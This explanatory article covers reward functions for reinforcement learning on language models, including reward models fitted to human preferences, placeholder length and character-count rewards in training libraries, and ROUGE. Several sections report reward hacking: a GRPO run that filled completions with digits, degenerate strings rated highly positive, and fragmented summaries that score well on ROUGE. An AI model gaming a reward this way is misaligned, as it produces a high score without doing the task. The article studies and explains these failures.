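# Placeholder rewards computed from output statistics and reward models learned from human preferences

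## Two ways to score a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train one in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, often ones that people wrote for the purpose. The result is the *supervised model*. Reinforcement learning comes next and needs no example answers. The network writes an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

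A *reward function* is any procedure that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, which training tries to increase. It can be a few lines of code that count characters, or a second neural network that researchers have fitted to thousands of human judgements. The training algorithm works with either, and average reward will rise in both cases if the software works, but what the rise means depends on how the reward was computed.

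### The training loop

Researchers call the network in training the *policy*. For a prompt $x$ it gives every possible output $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In each round the policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights a little. The altered policy then writes fresh outputs, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, puts the change to the weights in one line:

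$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The gradient term is the direction to move them to make output $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ is a score for how good $y$ was. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The raw reward makes a poor $\Psi$. If every score is positive, training pushes every output upwards, and only the small differences between pushes carry useful signal. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline. A simple one is the average score of the other outputs to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes three outputs, which score 2, 3 and 7. The output that scores 7 has a baseline of 2.5 and so a $\Psi$ of 4.5, while the other two get −3 and −1.5. Training makes the best output more likely at the expense of the others.

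The gradient in this formula runs only through the policy's probabilities. The reward enters as a number, and the algorithm works the same way however that number was computed, so a character count can take the place of a large neural network.

Much of the early work on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the policy beyond that range based on one batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the same method without clipping averaged −0.39.

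Clipping limits each step, but a long run of small steps can still carry the policy a long way from where it began. The usual remedy is to train on the reward minus a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's outputs drift away from those of the supervised model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula $r$ is the reward function, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take an output that the policy has become ten times likelier to write than the supervised model is. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the output loses 0.23 from its score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning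 Language Models from Human Preferences*, used that value of $\beta$ for summaries of news articles, with the pretrained model in the supervised model's place. They also give the policy at which this trade-off settles:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.23, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes the higher-scoring one about ten times as often. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a given difference in score affects how often the policy writes each output.

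*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, whereas maximising reward alone would tend to collapse them onto one kind of answer. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the model's scores are unreliable elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier that rates how positive a text sounds as the reward. Whatever the prompt, the policy produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

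Ziegler and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty in their style tasks. People judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty alone had to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty has much the same role with any reward that measures a single property of the text, such as a character count.

### A formula or a fitted network

A *placeholder reward* is a hand-written function that scores a model's output from simple statistics, such as its length or how many different letters it contains. It has no fitted weights and uses no human data. It always gives the same text the same score, takes almost no compute, and has a maximum the programmer can work out in advance. People mostly use placeholder rewards to check that training code runs.

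An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' project shows why such a check is useful. A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the policy was trained towards low ratings. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. With a reward for long outputs, the flipped sign would probably have made the outputs shorter, which would have been quick to notice and harmless.

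A *learned reward model* is a neural network fitted so that its scores predict which of two outputs people prefer. Researchers build one from a pretrained language model, because the scorer has to process language well. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts the list into a probability for each possible next token. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The builders replace the final layer with a *scalar head*, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get one score. The head's weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Fitting then adjusts the head and, usually, the rest of the network too.

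The reward model can be smaller than the policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. They found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and that the smaller one needed much less computing.

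Training a policy produces too many outputs for people to score them all. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a policy generated two million outputs during training, and the largest set of human labels had 60,000 entries. The reward model learns from a modest number of human judgements and then scores outputs that nobody has read.

### From choices to scores

The human judgements are *preference comparisons*, each recording a prompt, two outputs and the output that a person chose. In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked for marks out of ten, which look more informative, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently. Many marks bunched around 7 and 8, so simple labelling strategies could pass quality control. The marks also drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's newer outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction,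 likewise gives inconsistent scores as the reason to ask people which of two outputs is better.

A choice between two texts contains no number, so the fitting needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model is that rule. Give output A a strength of $e^{r(A)}$ and output B a strength of $e^{r(B)}$, and let the probability that a person prefers A be A's share of the total strength. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives the form that most papers use:

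$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As the gap $r(A) - r(B)$ grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A over B, so if they are three times as likely to choose A as B, $r(A)$ should exceed $r(B)$ by $\ln 3$.

Fitting means finding the scores under which the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the thing to maximise into a thing to minimise. Each comparison then contributes a loss of

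$$-\log P(\text{the output that the person chose})$$

Suppose that 20 people compare A with B and 15 choose A. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that a person prefers A. The total loss is $-15 \ln p - 5 \ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the score gap is $20p - 15$, which is zero when $p = 0.75$. The best-fitting gap is therefore $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, about 1.10. The average loss per person is 0.56 at that gap, 0.69 with no gap, and 0.80 with a gap of 3, so predicting near certainty about a pair that divides people gives a higher loss than predicting even odds. The best-fitting gap is finite because five people chose B. If all 20 had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

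In practice most pairs get one judgement, so the loss compares the model's prediction with a single choice. Suppose the reward model currently gives $r(A) = 2.0$ and $r(B) = 0.5$. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted preference for A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.82. The loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20, if the person chose A, and $-\ln 0.18$, about 1.70, if they chose B. The strength of the correction to the weights is the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make. If the person chose A, the correction moves the two scores apart with a strength of 0.18, and if they chose B, it moves them together with a strength of 0.82.

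The reward model scores every output with the same weights, so it cannot store a separate score gap for each pair. The weights have to capture properties of text that account for many choices at once, which is how single judgements add up to something like the 15-in-20 case. Liu and colleagues show that for a reward model with fixed internal features, fitting the choices reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. Any property that correlates with people's choices will help the fit, even if it was not the reason for them.

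### Why only differences count

The Bradley–Terry formula depends on the scores only through the difference $r(A) - r(B)$. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The choices therefore don't determine where zero lies, and a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether an output is good.

Researchers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset. When people compare only outputs to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts without changing the loss. This variation does little harm in training, because a baseline taken over outputs to the same prompt subtracts the constant. The constant also cancels in the formula for the ideal policy.

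Doubling the scores in the example to 4.0 and 1.0 widens the gap between them and raises the predicted preference from 0.82 to 0.95. Comparing that prediction with the human choices in the data can show whether it is too high. The gap between two learned scores therefore has a unit, the log-odds of a human choice. A character count has a natural zero and its own unit, but 20 extra characters don't correspond to any particular probability that a person prefers the longer text, so anyone using such a reward has to choose its scale relative to $\beta$ by hand.

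*Pairwise accuracy* can be computed for any reward function, whatever its unit. It is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in fitting) in which the reward function scores the human-preferred output higher. Random guessing gives about 50%. Because the measure uses only the order of the two scores, it can compare a formula whose scores have no probabilistic interpretation with a reward model that has billions of weights.

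Because people disagree, the highest accuracy a reward function can reach is well below 100%. On the pair that split 15 to 5, no reward function can match more than 75% of the choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, fitted reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were used in the fitting and 69.6% for the group left out. The reward models may still be below the highest possible accuracy, even though the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, because a predictor can match people's choices more often than people match each other's. On the 15-to-5 pair, two people picked at random would agree only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), while a predictor that always named the majority's choice would be right 75% of the time.

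### How the method reached language models

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. Elo chess ratings also use it. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the $\ln 3$ in the worked example equals about 191 points. In all these uses, each item or player has its own strength, estimated from its results, so an output that nobody has compared with anything gets no score.

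*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) removed that restriction for neural policies by using a network to compute the strength, which let it score behaviour that no person had judged. The policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model's score for a clip was the sum of its scores for the moments in it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

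They also adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 0.95, and the loss from a single careless click is at most 3.0.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to pretrained language models in 2019. Earlier reinforcement learning on text had mostly relied on formulas, such as scores for word overlap with a human-written reference. They fitted reward models on top of a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, for two tasks of continuing a story in a given style and two of summarising. To get more out of each prompt that a labeller read, they showed four outputs and asked for the best. The chosen output's probability is then its share of the strength of all four, which with two outputs is the Bradley–Terry formula again. (The loss as printed in the paper lacks its minus sign, which may puzzle a reader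 who tries to minimise it.)

The next two projects changed the data collection more than the mathematics. Stiennon and colleagues went back to comparing two outputs at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine outputs to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. When these comparisons were shuffled in with those from other prompts, the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data, because each output appeared in several comparisons. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. Liu and colleagues still present supervised fine-tuning, a Bradley–Terry reward model and then reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline, alongside newer methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

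### Checks against a known answer

When a prompt has a known correct answer, a program can compare the policy's final answer with it and return a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call these *verifiable rewards*, and much recent reinforcement learning uses them instead of a placeholder reward or a learned reward model.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the policy writes "The answer is 408." on one attempt and "The answer is 418." on another. A check for the correct answer returns 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A length reward gives both the same score because they have the same number of characters. A learned reward model estimates which sentence people would choose, and it favours the correct one only if its scores happen to track whether the arithmetic is right.

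Correct-answer checks are easy to confuse with placeholder rewards because both are usually short programs without fitted weights. A check gives a high score only to text that contains the right answer, whereas a placeholder reward gives one to any text with the right surface statistics, whether or not the model has done the task. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning projects turn them off entirely. A plausible reason is that a policy has less room to drift into high-scoring nonsense when a high score requires a correct answer.

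These checks cannot rank two correct answers by clarity, and many requests have no correct answer. About 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. A short story about a bear at the beach, for example, cannot be checked against an answer key, so its score has to come from people's preferences or some stand-in for them.

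## Length and letter-count rewards in training library examples

Most developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning don't write the training algorithm themselves. They install a library, such as Hugging Face's open-source TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), copy one of its example scripts and replace the parts they need to change. The scripts need a reward function, and in 2025 the first TRL example new users saw used a placeholder reward.

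A placeholder reward suits an example script because it takes one line of code and runs on any text. Users can also check the result because they know in advance what the policy should learn to do, such as write short replies.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The release history in von Werra's *TRL* (2026) dates version 0.14.0 of the library to 29 January 2025. The documentation for that version includes Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to a training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Its quick-start script trains a model with half a billion parameters on prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts. The dataset also contains an example completion for each prompt (a completion is the text that follows the prompt), but the script ignores them. A comment in the code describes the reward as favouring completions close to 20 characters long. The code itself returned

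`abs(20 - len(completion))`

which is the distance between the completion's length and 20. A completion of exactly 20 characters scored 0, the lowest score possible. One of 500 characters scored 480, and an empty one scored 20. Since training pushes the reward up, the script trained the model to write as much as it could, up to the default limit of 256 tokens.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a user pointed out that the score grows without bound as the completion gets longer. Another user had reported the same problem to the developers. By April 2025 Hugging Face had put a minus sign in front of the expression. A 20-character completion still scores 0, but that is now the highest possible score, and a 500-character completion scores −480.

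The average reward would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have climbed steadily, as it does in a healthy run. Hugging Face estimates that the script takes about a day on eight GPUs. The trainer also logged the average completion length in tokens. A 20-character reply is about five tokens long, so the average should have settled near five under the reward described in the comment, but it would have grown instead. When Ziegler and colleagues flipped the sign of a learned reward, they had no such target to compare with and had to find the error in the outputs.

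Scoring two strings by hand is quicker still, but the choice of strings matters. Elsewhere in the same guide, Hugging Face tests a different reward on the completions " blue." and " in the sky.", which have 6 and 12 characters. The faulty function gives them 14 and 8. These scores might reveal that the order is wrong, but not that the score has no upper limit. Scoring a string of 20 characters and one of 500 reveals both problems.

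### From letter counts to checked answers

By version 0.22.1, released on 29 August 2025, the quick start had a new set of prompts and a new reward, the number of different characters in the completion. Hugging Face labelled the reward a dummy for demonstration purposes. Although the function's name refers to letters, it counts every distinct character, including spaces, punctuation and digits, and treats capital and small letters as different characters. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." scores 29, for the 26 small letters, the capital T, the space and the full stop.

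The same guide has a script for training a 72-billion-parameter model on five machines with eight GPUs each, using four machines for training and one for generating text. It also uses the distinct-character count as its reward. In a job of that size, the likely faults are in communication between machines and in memory use, and a reward that takes almost no time to compute is unlikely to add more. The resulting model doesn't need to be useful for the script to reveal these faults.

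In 2026 the placeholder disappeared from the quick start. The example von Werra gives for version 1.0.0, released on 30 March 2026, draws its prompts from a dataset of about 103,000 maths problems and checks the model's answers. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, a program parses the model's answer and the reference answer and tests whether they match, skipping the problem if it can't parse the reference. The script is shorter than the old one because the library now includes the reward function. A rising reward now means that the model is getting more answers right.

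The documentation had contained examples of such checks from the start, along with a reward that is harder to classify. That reward gives 1 to a completion that encloses its reasoning and its answer in particular tags, and 0 to anything else. In Hugging Face's own test, a completion that correctly works out (3 + 1) × 2 as 8 but leaves out the tags scores 0. A completion with the tags would score 1 even if the arithmetic were wrong. Used alone, this reward has the same weakness as a letter count. However, developers usually add it to a correctness check, and the tags make the answer easy for the checking program to find. TRL sums the scores when a user supplies several reward functions.

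### Toy rewards in other libraries

Other training libraries have similar functions. Oumi (2025) includes a set of length rewards, which a comment in the source code calls toys for experimentation and demonstration, adding that most users should write their own. They count words, separated by spaces, and come with targets of 5, 10 and 20 words. The "sharp" version is the corrected TRL formula applied to words. The "soft" version is

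$$r = \frac{n}{t}\, e^{\,1 - n/t}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $t$ is the target. It reaches its maximum of 1 when $n = t$ and always lies between 0 and 1. With a target of 5, a 20-word completion scores −15 under the sharp version and 0.20 under the soft one. At 500 words the soft score is practically 0 and the sharp score is −495, so the soft version limits how much a single very long completion can affect the average.

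*Reward Function*, a guide for another training library, Swift, shows how to add a custom reward by defining a "dummy" one that returns 1 if the completion is longer than 1,024 characters and 0 otherwise. A Hugging Face course includes a minimal GRPO script that uses the completion's length as the reward.

Swift also has length formulas that are not placeholders. Its "cosine" reward first checks the answer against a reference. By default, a correct answer scores 1.0 when it is very short and falls towards 0.5 as it approaches the length limit, while a wrong answer rises from −0.5 to 0. Even the longest correct answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one. Length only adjusts the score among correct answers or among wrong ones, whereas the dummy reward depends on length alone.

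### One question scored by hand

For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", TRL's corrected reward gives −4 to the reply "The capital is Canberra.", which is right and has 24 characters, and −2 to "The capital is Sydney.", which is wrong and has 22. The wrong reply scores higher because "Sydney" is two letters shorter than "Canberra".

The distinct-character count gives both replies a score of 16. Both contain the 11 different characters of "The capital is " and add five new ones. "Canberra." adds C, n, b, r and the full stop, and "Sydney." adds S, y, d, n and the full stop. Oumi's word counts also tie, since both replies have four words, and Swift's dummy gives both 0.

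The table adds two sentences that don't answer the question at all.

| Reply | First TRL reward (wrong sign) | Corrected TRL reward | Distinct characters | Oumi's sharp reward, 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra. | 4 | −4 | 16 | −1 |
| The capital is Sydney. | 2 | −2 | 16 | −1 |
| Bananas are yellow. | 1 | −1 | 12 | −2 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | 24 | −24 | 29 | −4 |

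The sentence about bananas scores highest under the corrected TRL reward, and the one about the fox has the most distinct characters. The faulty TRL reward ranks Canberra above Sydney only because it gives longer text a higher score.

Two separate properties of these functions cause the trouble. A placeholder of this sort computes some statistic $s(y)$ of the output, such as its length, and turns it into a score:

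$$r(x, y) = g(s(y))$$

The prompt $x$ appears on the left but not on the right. TRL passes the prompts to every reward function, but these functions discard them, so a given reply gets the same score whatever the question was. Suppose the replies are "Canberra." and "Sydney.", with 9 and 7 characters. The corrected TRL reward gives them −11 and −13, so "Canberra." scores higher, which is right if the question asks for the capital of Australia. It also scores higher if the question is "What is the largest city in Australia?", which is wrong. Any function that ignores the prompt either ranks the replies correctly for one question and incorrectly for the other, or ties on both.

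The second property is that any two outputs with the same statistic get the same score, however much their meanings differ. A reward for replies half as long as the question would avoid the first problem, because it depends on the prompt, but it would still give the same score to any two equally long replies to the same question.

Under the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the supervised model. The Canberra and Sydney sentences have the same distinct-character count, so a policy that wrote the Canberra sentence seven times as often as the Sydney one would still do so at the optimum for that reward, although it would write both less often than strings with more distinct characters. With the 20-character reward and $\beta$ at 1, the two-point difference multiplies the odds of Sydney against Canberra by $e^2$,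 about 7.4, so training on length would make the wrong sentence slightly more common than the right one.

### How GRPO uses the scores

The guide containing these examples describes GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt the policy writes a group of completions, eight by default in TRL, and the algorithm turns their rewards into *advantages*, which play the part of $\Psi$ in the update rule:

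$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the completions in that group. For the three outputs in the earlier example, with scores of 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the advantages are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Multiplying every score by 100 would leave the advantages unchanged, so a programmer who uses a character count as a placeholder doesn't need to decide how much one character is worth relative to the other terms in the training objective, except for the KL penalty.

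Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Suppose seven completions in a group have 256 characters and the eighth has 255. Under the corrected 20-character reward, the seven score −236 and the eighth scores −235. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the eighth had been 20 characters, with a reward of 0, its advantage would still have been 2.65. Users can turn the division off, but Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends directly on the scale of the rewards.

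When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. TRL logs the fraction of samples for which this happens. Swift's dummy reward can easily cause it at the start of a run. If the policy usually answers in a few sentences, all eight completions will fall short of 1,024 characters and score 0, and learning can't start until the policy happens to write a longer one. The reward can therefore stay flat even when the software works correctly, which is a drawback in a reward meant for testing software.

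The original form of GRPO affected completion length whatever the reward. It averaged the loss over the tokens of each completion, so each token in a bad 200-token completion was penalized a tenth as much as each token in an equally bad 20-token one. Hugging Face changed this in its implementation by April 2025, citing research that had found a bias in response length. Before that change, testing the trainer with a length reward would have mixed the effects of the reward with those of the algorithm.

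### A run that got stuck

In the blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee ran the quick start with the corrected reward on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The run used four GPUs, eight completions per prompt and the default limit of 256 tokens. Apart from the model and some extra logging, the only change was a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$).

The model began to fill every completion to the length limit with random numbers, whatever the prompt, instead of learning to write 20-character summaries. All the completions in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so the advantages were zero and the model stopped improving. This happened before training had covered 1% of the dataset.

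The policy may have filled its allowance with numbers because the limit counts tokens while the reward counts characters. English prose averages roughly four characters per token, so a prose completion that reaches the 256-token limit has about 1,000 characters and scores about −980. If each token is a single digit, a completion of the same length has 256 characters and scores −236. For a policy that often ran to the limit, switching to digits would have been a large gain. It would also explain the exact tie, since 256-token completions have the same number of characters only if their tokens have the same average length. A string of digits that stopped early would have scored higher still, but GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and by then the policy was writing only full-length strings of digits.

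The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse. Advantages are typically around 1 in size, and at $\beta = 0.001$ a divergence of 10 adds a penalty of only 0.01. Once the advantages had all reached zero, the penalty was the only term left for the algorithm to reduce. The measured divergence then fell from a high value to around 0.05 and stayed there for the rest of the run, while the reward remained flat.

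Mukherjee suggests using a larger model, a better system prompt, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty, or a second language model that penalises incoherent text. The post reports no runs with any of these remedies and describes only one collapse, so it doesn't show how often the quick start fails in this way. It does show that a placeholder reward can't always confirm that the code works. The trainer did what its formulas specify, but the reward never came near its maximum of 0, and a user who saw only the reward curve could reasonably have looked for a bug. The library's default $\beta$ was 0.04 in version 0.14.0 and 0 in version 0.22.1, so in the later version the distinct-character example trained with no KL penalty unless the user added one.

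### An untrained network as the scorer

A placeholder can also be a neural network. Some training code requires a reward model, not a function, so testing it takes a network that returns a number. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to TRL's version of proximal policy optimization, gives a command to check that the trainer runs. The command uses Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter language model, as the starting policy, the supervised model and the reward model. Hugging Face calls the last of these a "dummy reward model".

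TRL loads a reward model as a network with one output. Pythia has no scalar head, the layer that produces this output, so Transformers, the Hugging Face library that does the loading, has to add one. Hugging Face's *Training and fine-tuning* states that such heads are "instantiated randomly when not present" in the pretrained model. *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API*, a chapter of the Hugging Face course, adds that the software prints a warning about the new random weights and encourages the user to train the model. The dummy run skips that training, so its scores come from a pretrained network with a randomly initialized head.

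Unlike a character count, this scorer processes the prompt. Its score is $w \cdot h(x, y)$, where $h(x, y)$ is the network's list of numbers for the question and reply together and $w$ is the head's list of weights. It will almost certainly score the Canberra and Sydney sentences differently, and the Sydney sentence's score will change if the question changes. These differences don't reflect which reply people prefer, because the weights were not learned from anyone's preferences.

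A reward head with random weights is, on average, no better than guessing at picking the human-preferred output. The weights normally come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so the head $w$ is exactly as likely as the head $-w$, which ranks every pair the opposite way. If one head picks the human-preferred output in 56% of comparisons, its negation does so in 44%, and the average over all possible heads is 50%. A particular head can land somewhat above or below 50% by luck, for instance if its weights happen to respond to length.

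The policy can still learn to raise the random head's score by drifting towards whatever kind of text the head scores highly. The guide advises users to watch the reward minus the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works as intended, but it can also keep rising with a random head. Repeating the run with a different random seed gives a different head, and the policy may drift towards a different kind of text.

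An early copy of the introductory page for Hugging Face's *TRL* library shows how to turn this dummy into a real reward model. The script there loads a pretrained model with one output, as in the dummy case, and then trains it on a dataset of preference comparisons using the Bradley–Terry fit described earlier. The GRPO example with the wrong-sign length reward is just below it on the page.

The PPO guide also reports a run with a trained reward model. It starts from the same Pythia model, after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, and uses a reward model from earlier research on that task. The policy generated a million completions, compared with 10,000 in the dummy run. Hugging Face used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the summaries. The trained policy's summaries had a preference rate of 64.7%, and the supervised model's had 33.0%.

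Hugging Face doesn't state what each set of summaries competed against. The two figures add up to 97.7%, so they could come from a direct contest with a few ties, or from separate comparisons with a third set of summaries. The judge was a language model, whose preferences may differ from people's. Still, the gap is wide, and the judge took no part in the training. Hugging Face reports no preference rate for the dummy run and offers the command only as a way to check that the trainer runs.

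## Word overlap against human choices in summarisation

The character and word counts in the library examples ignore the prompt. Before learned reward models became common, researchers who trained summarisers used ROUGE, a statistic that depends on the prompt. It measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same document. ROUGE has no fitted weights, but researchers used it to train and rank models, not just as a placeholder. Summarisation is therefore an early task on which people judged models trained on a text statistic and models trained on a learned reward model.

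### How ROUGE scores a summary

The measures come from a software package that Lin, in *ROUGE*, described in 2004. ROUGE-N counts runs of N consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{runs of } N \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all runs of } N \text{ words in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the summary. The score combines the two, usually as their harmonic mean.

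The table compares four candidates with the reference "police killed the gunman". The first two are from Lin, and the other two show how poorly the score can reflect meaning.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

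ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the first two candidates the same scores, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L distinguishes them because it accounts for word order across the whole sentence, and Lin uses the pair to argue for it. But the third candidate also reports the opposite of what happened and gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The fourth reports the right event in other words and scores lowest on all three measures.

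Lin checked the measures against human scores from the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly evaluation of summarisation systems. On its 2002 test of 100-word summaries, the correlation between a system's average ROUGE-2 score and its average human score was 0.99. That result covers 14 systems, each averaged over 295 summaries, and averaging removes most of the error in individual scores. Training is a harder test because it requires identifying which of several summaries of the same article is better.

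*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of individual summaries. The study used 500 news articles with five summaries each, all rated by five crowd workers, and found rank correlations of only 0.26 to 0.29. It counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was among the top two for its article. About 40% of the summaries that ROUGE identified as good met this definition. Random selection would have been right at most 40% of the time, ties aside, because only two of each article's five summaries could qualify. Disagreement among the crowd workers may explain some of the weak results.

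### What happened when a model trained on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural summariser on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, first to imitate the reference summaries and then by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most likely next word. The score $\Psi$ that multiplies the sampled summary's update was its ROUGE-L minus that of the other summary, which served as the baseline.

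They compared this with a mixed objective that kept some imitation going during the reinforcement learning:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rl}}$ is the loss for the ROUGE reward and $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the loss for predicting the reference word by word. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, mainly correcting for the large difference in size between the two losses, so a value this close to 1 doesn't mean there is almost no imitation.

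Human evaluators then read the summaries of 100 test articles side by side, without knowing which model wrote each one. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and again for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
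| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and slightly below the mixed model on ROUGE-2. Its summaries were rated the least relevant and, by more than two and a half points, the least readable. Each average comes from 500 ratings per model, so the readability gap is unlikely to be chance.

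The usual fault was a run of broken sentences towards the end. In a summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, the model produced "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's scored 41.58 and the mixed model's 44.00. The fragments contain names and phrases common in news summaries, and ROUGE counts a match whether or not the words around it form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

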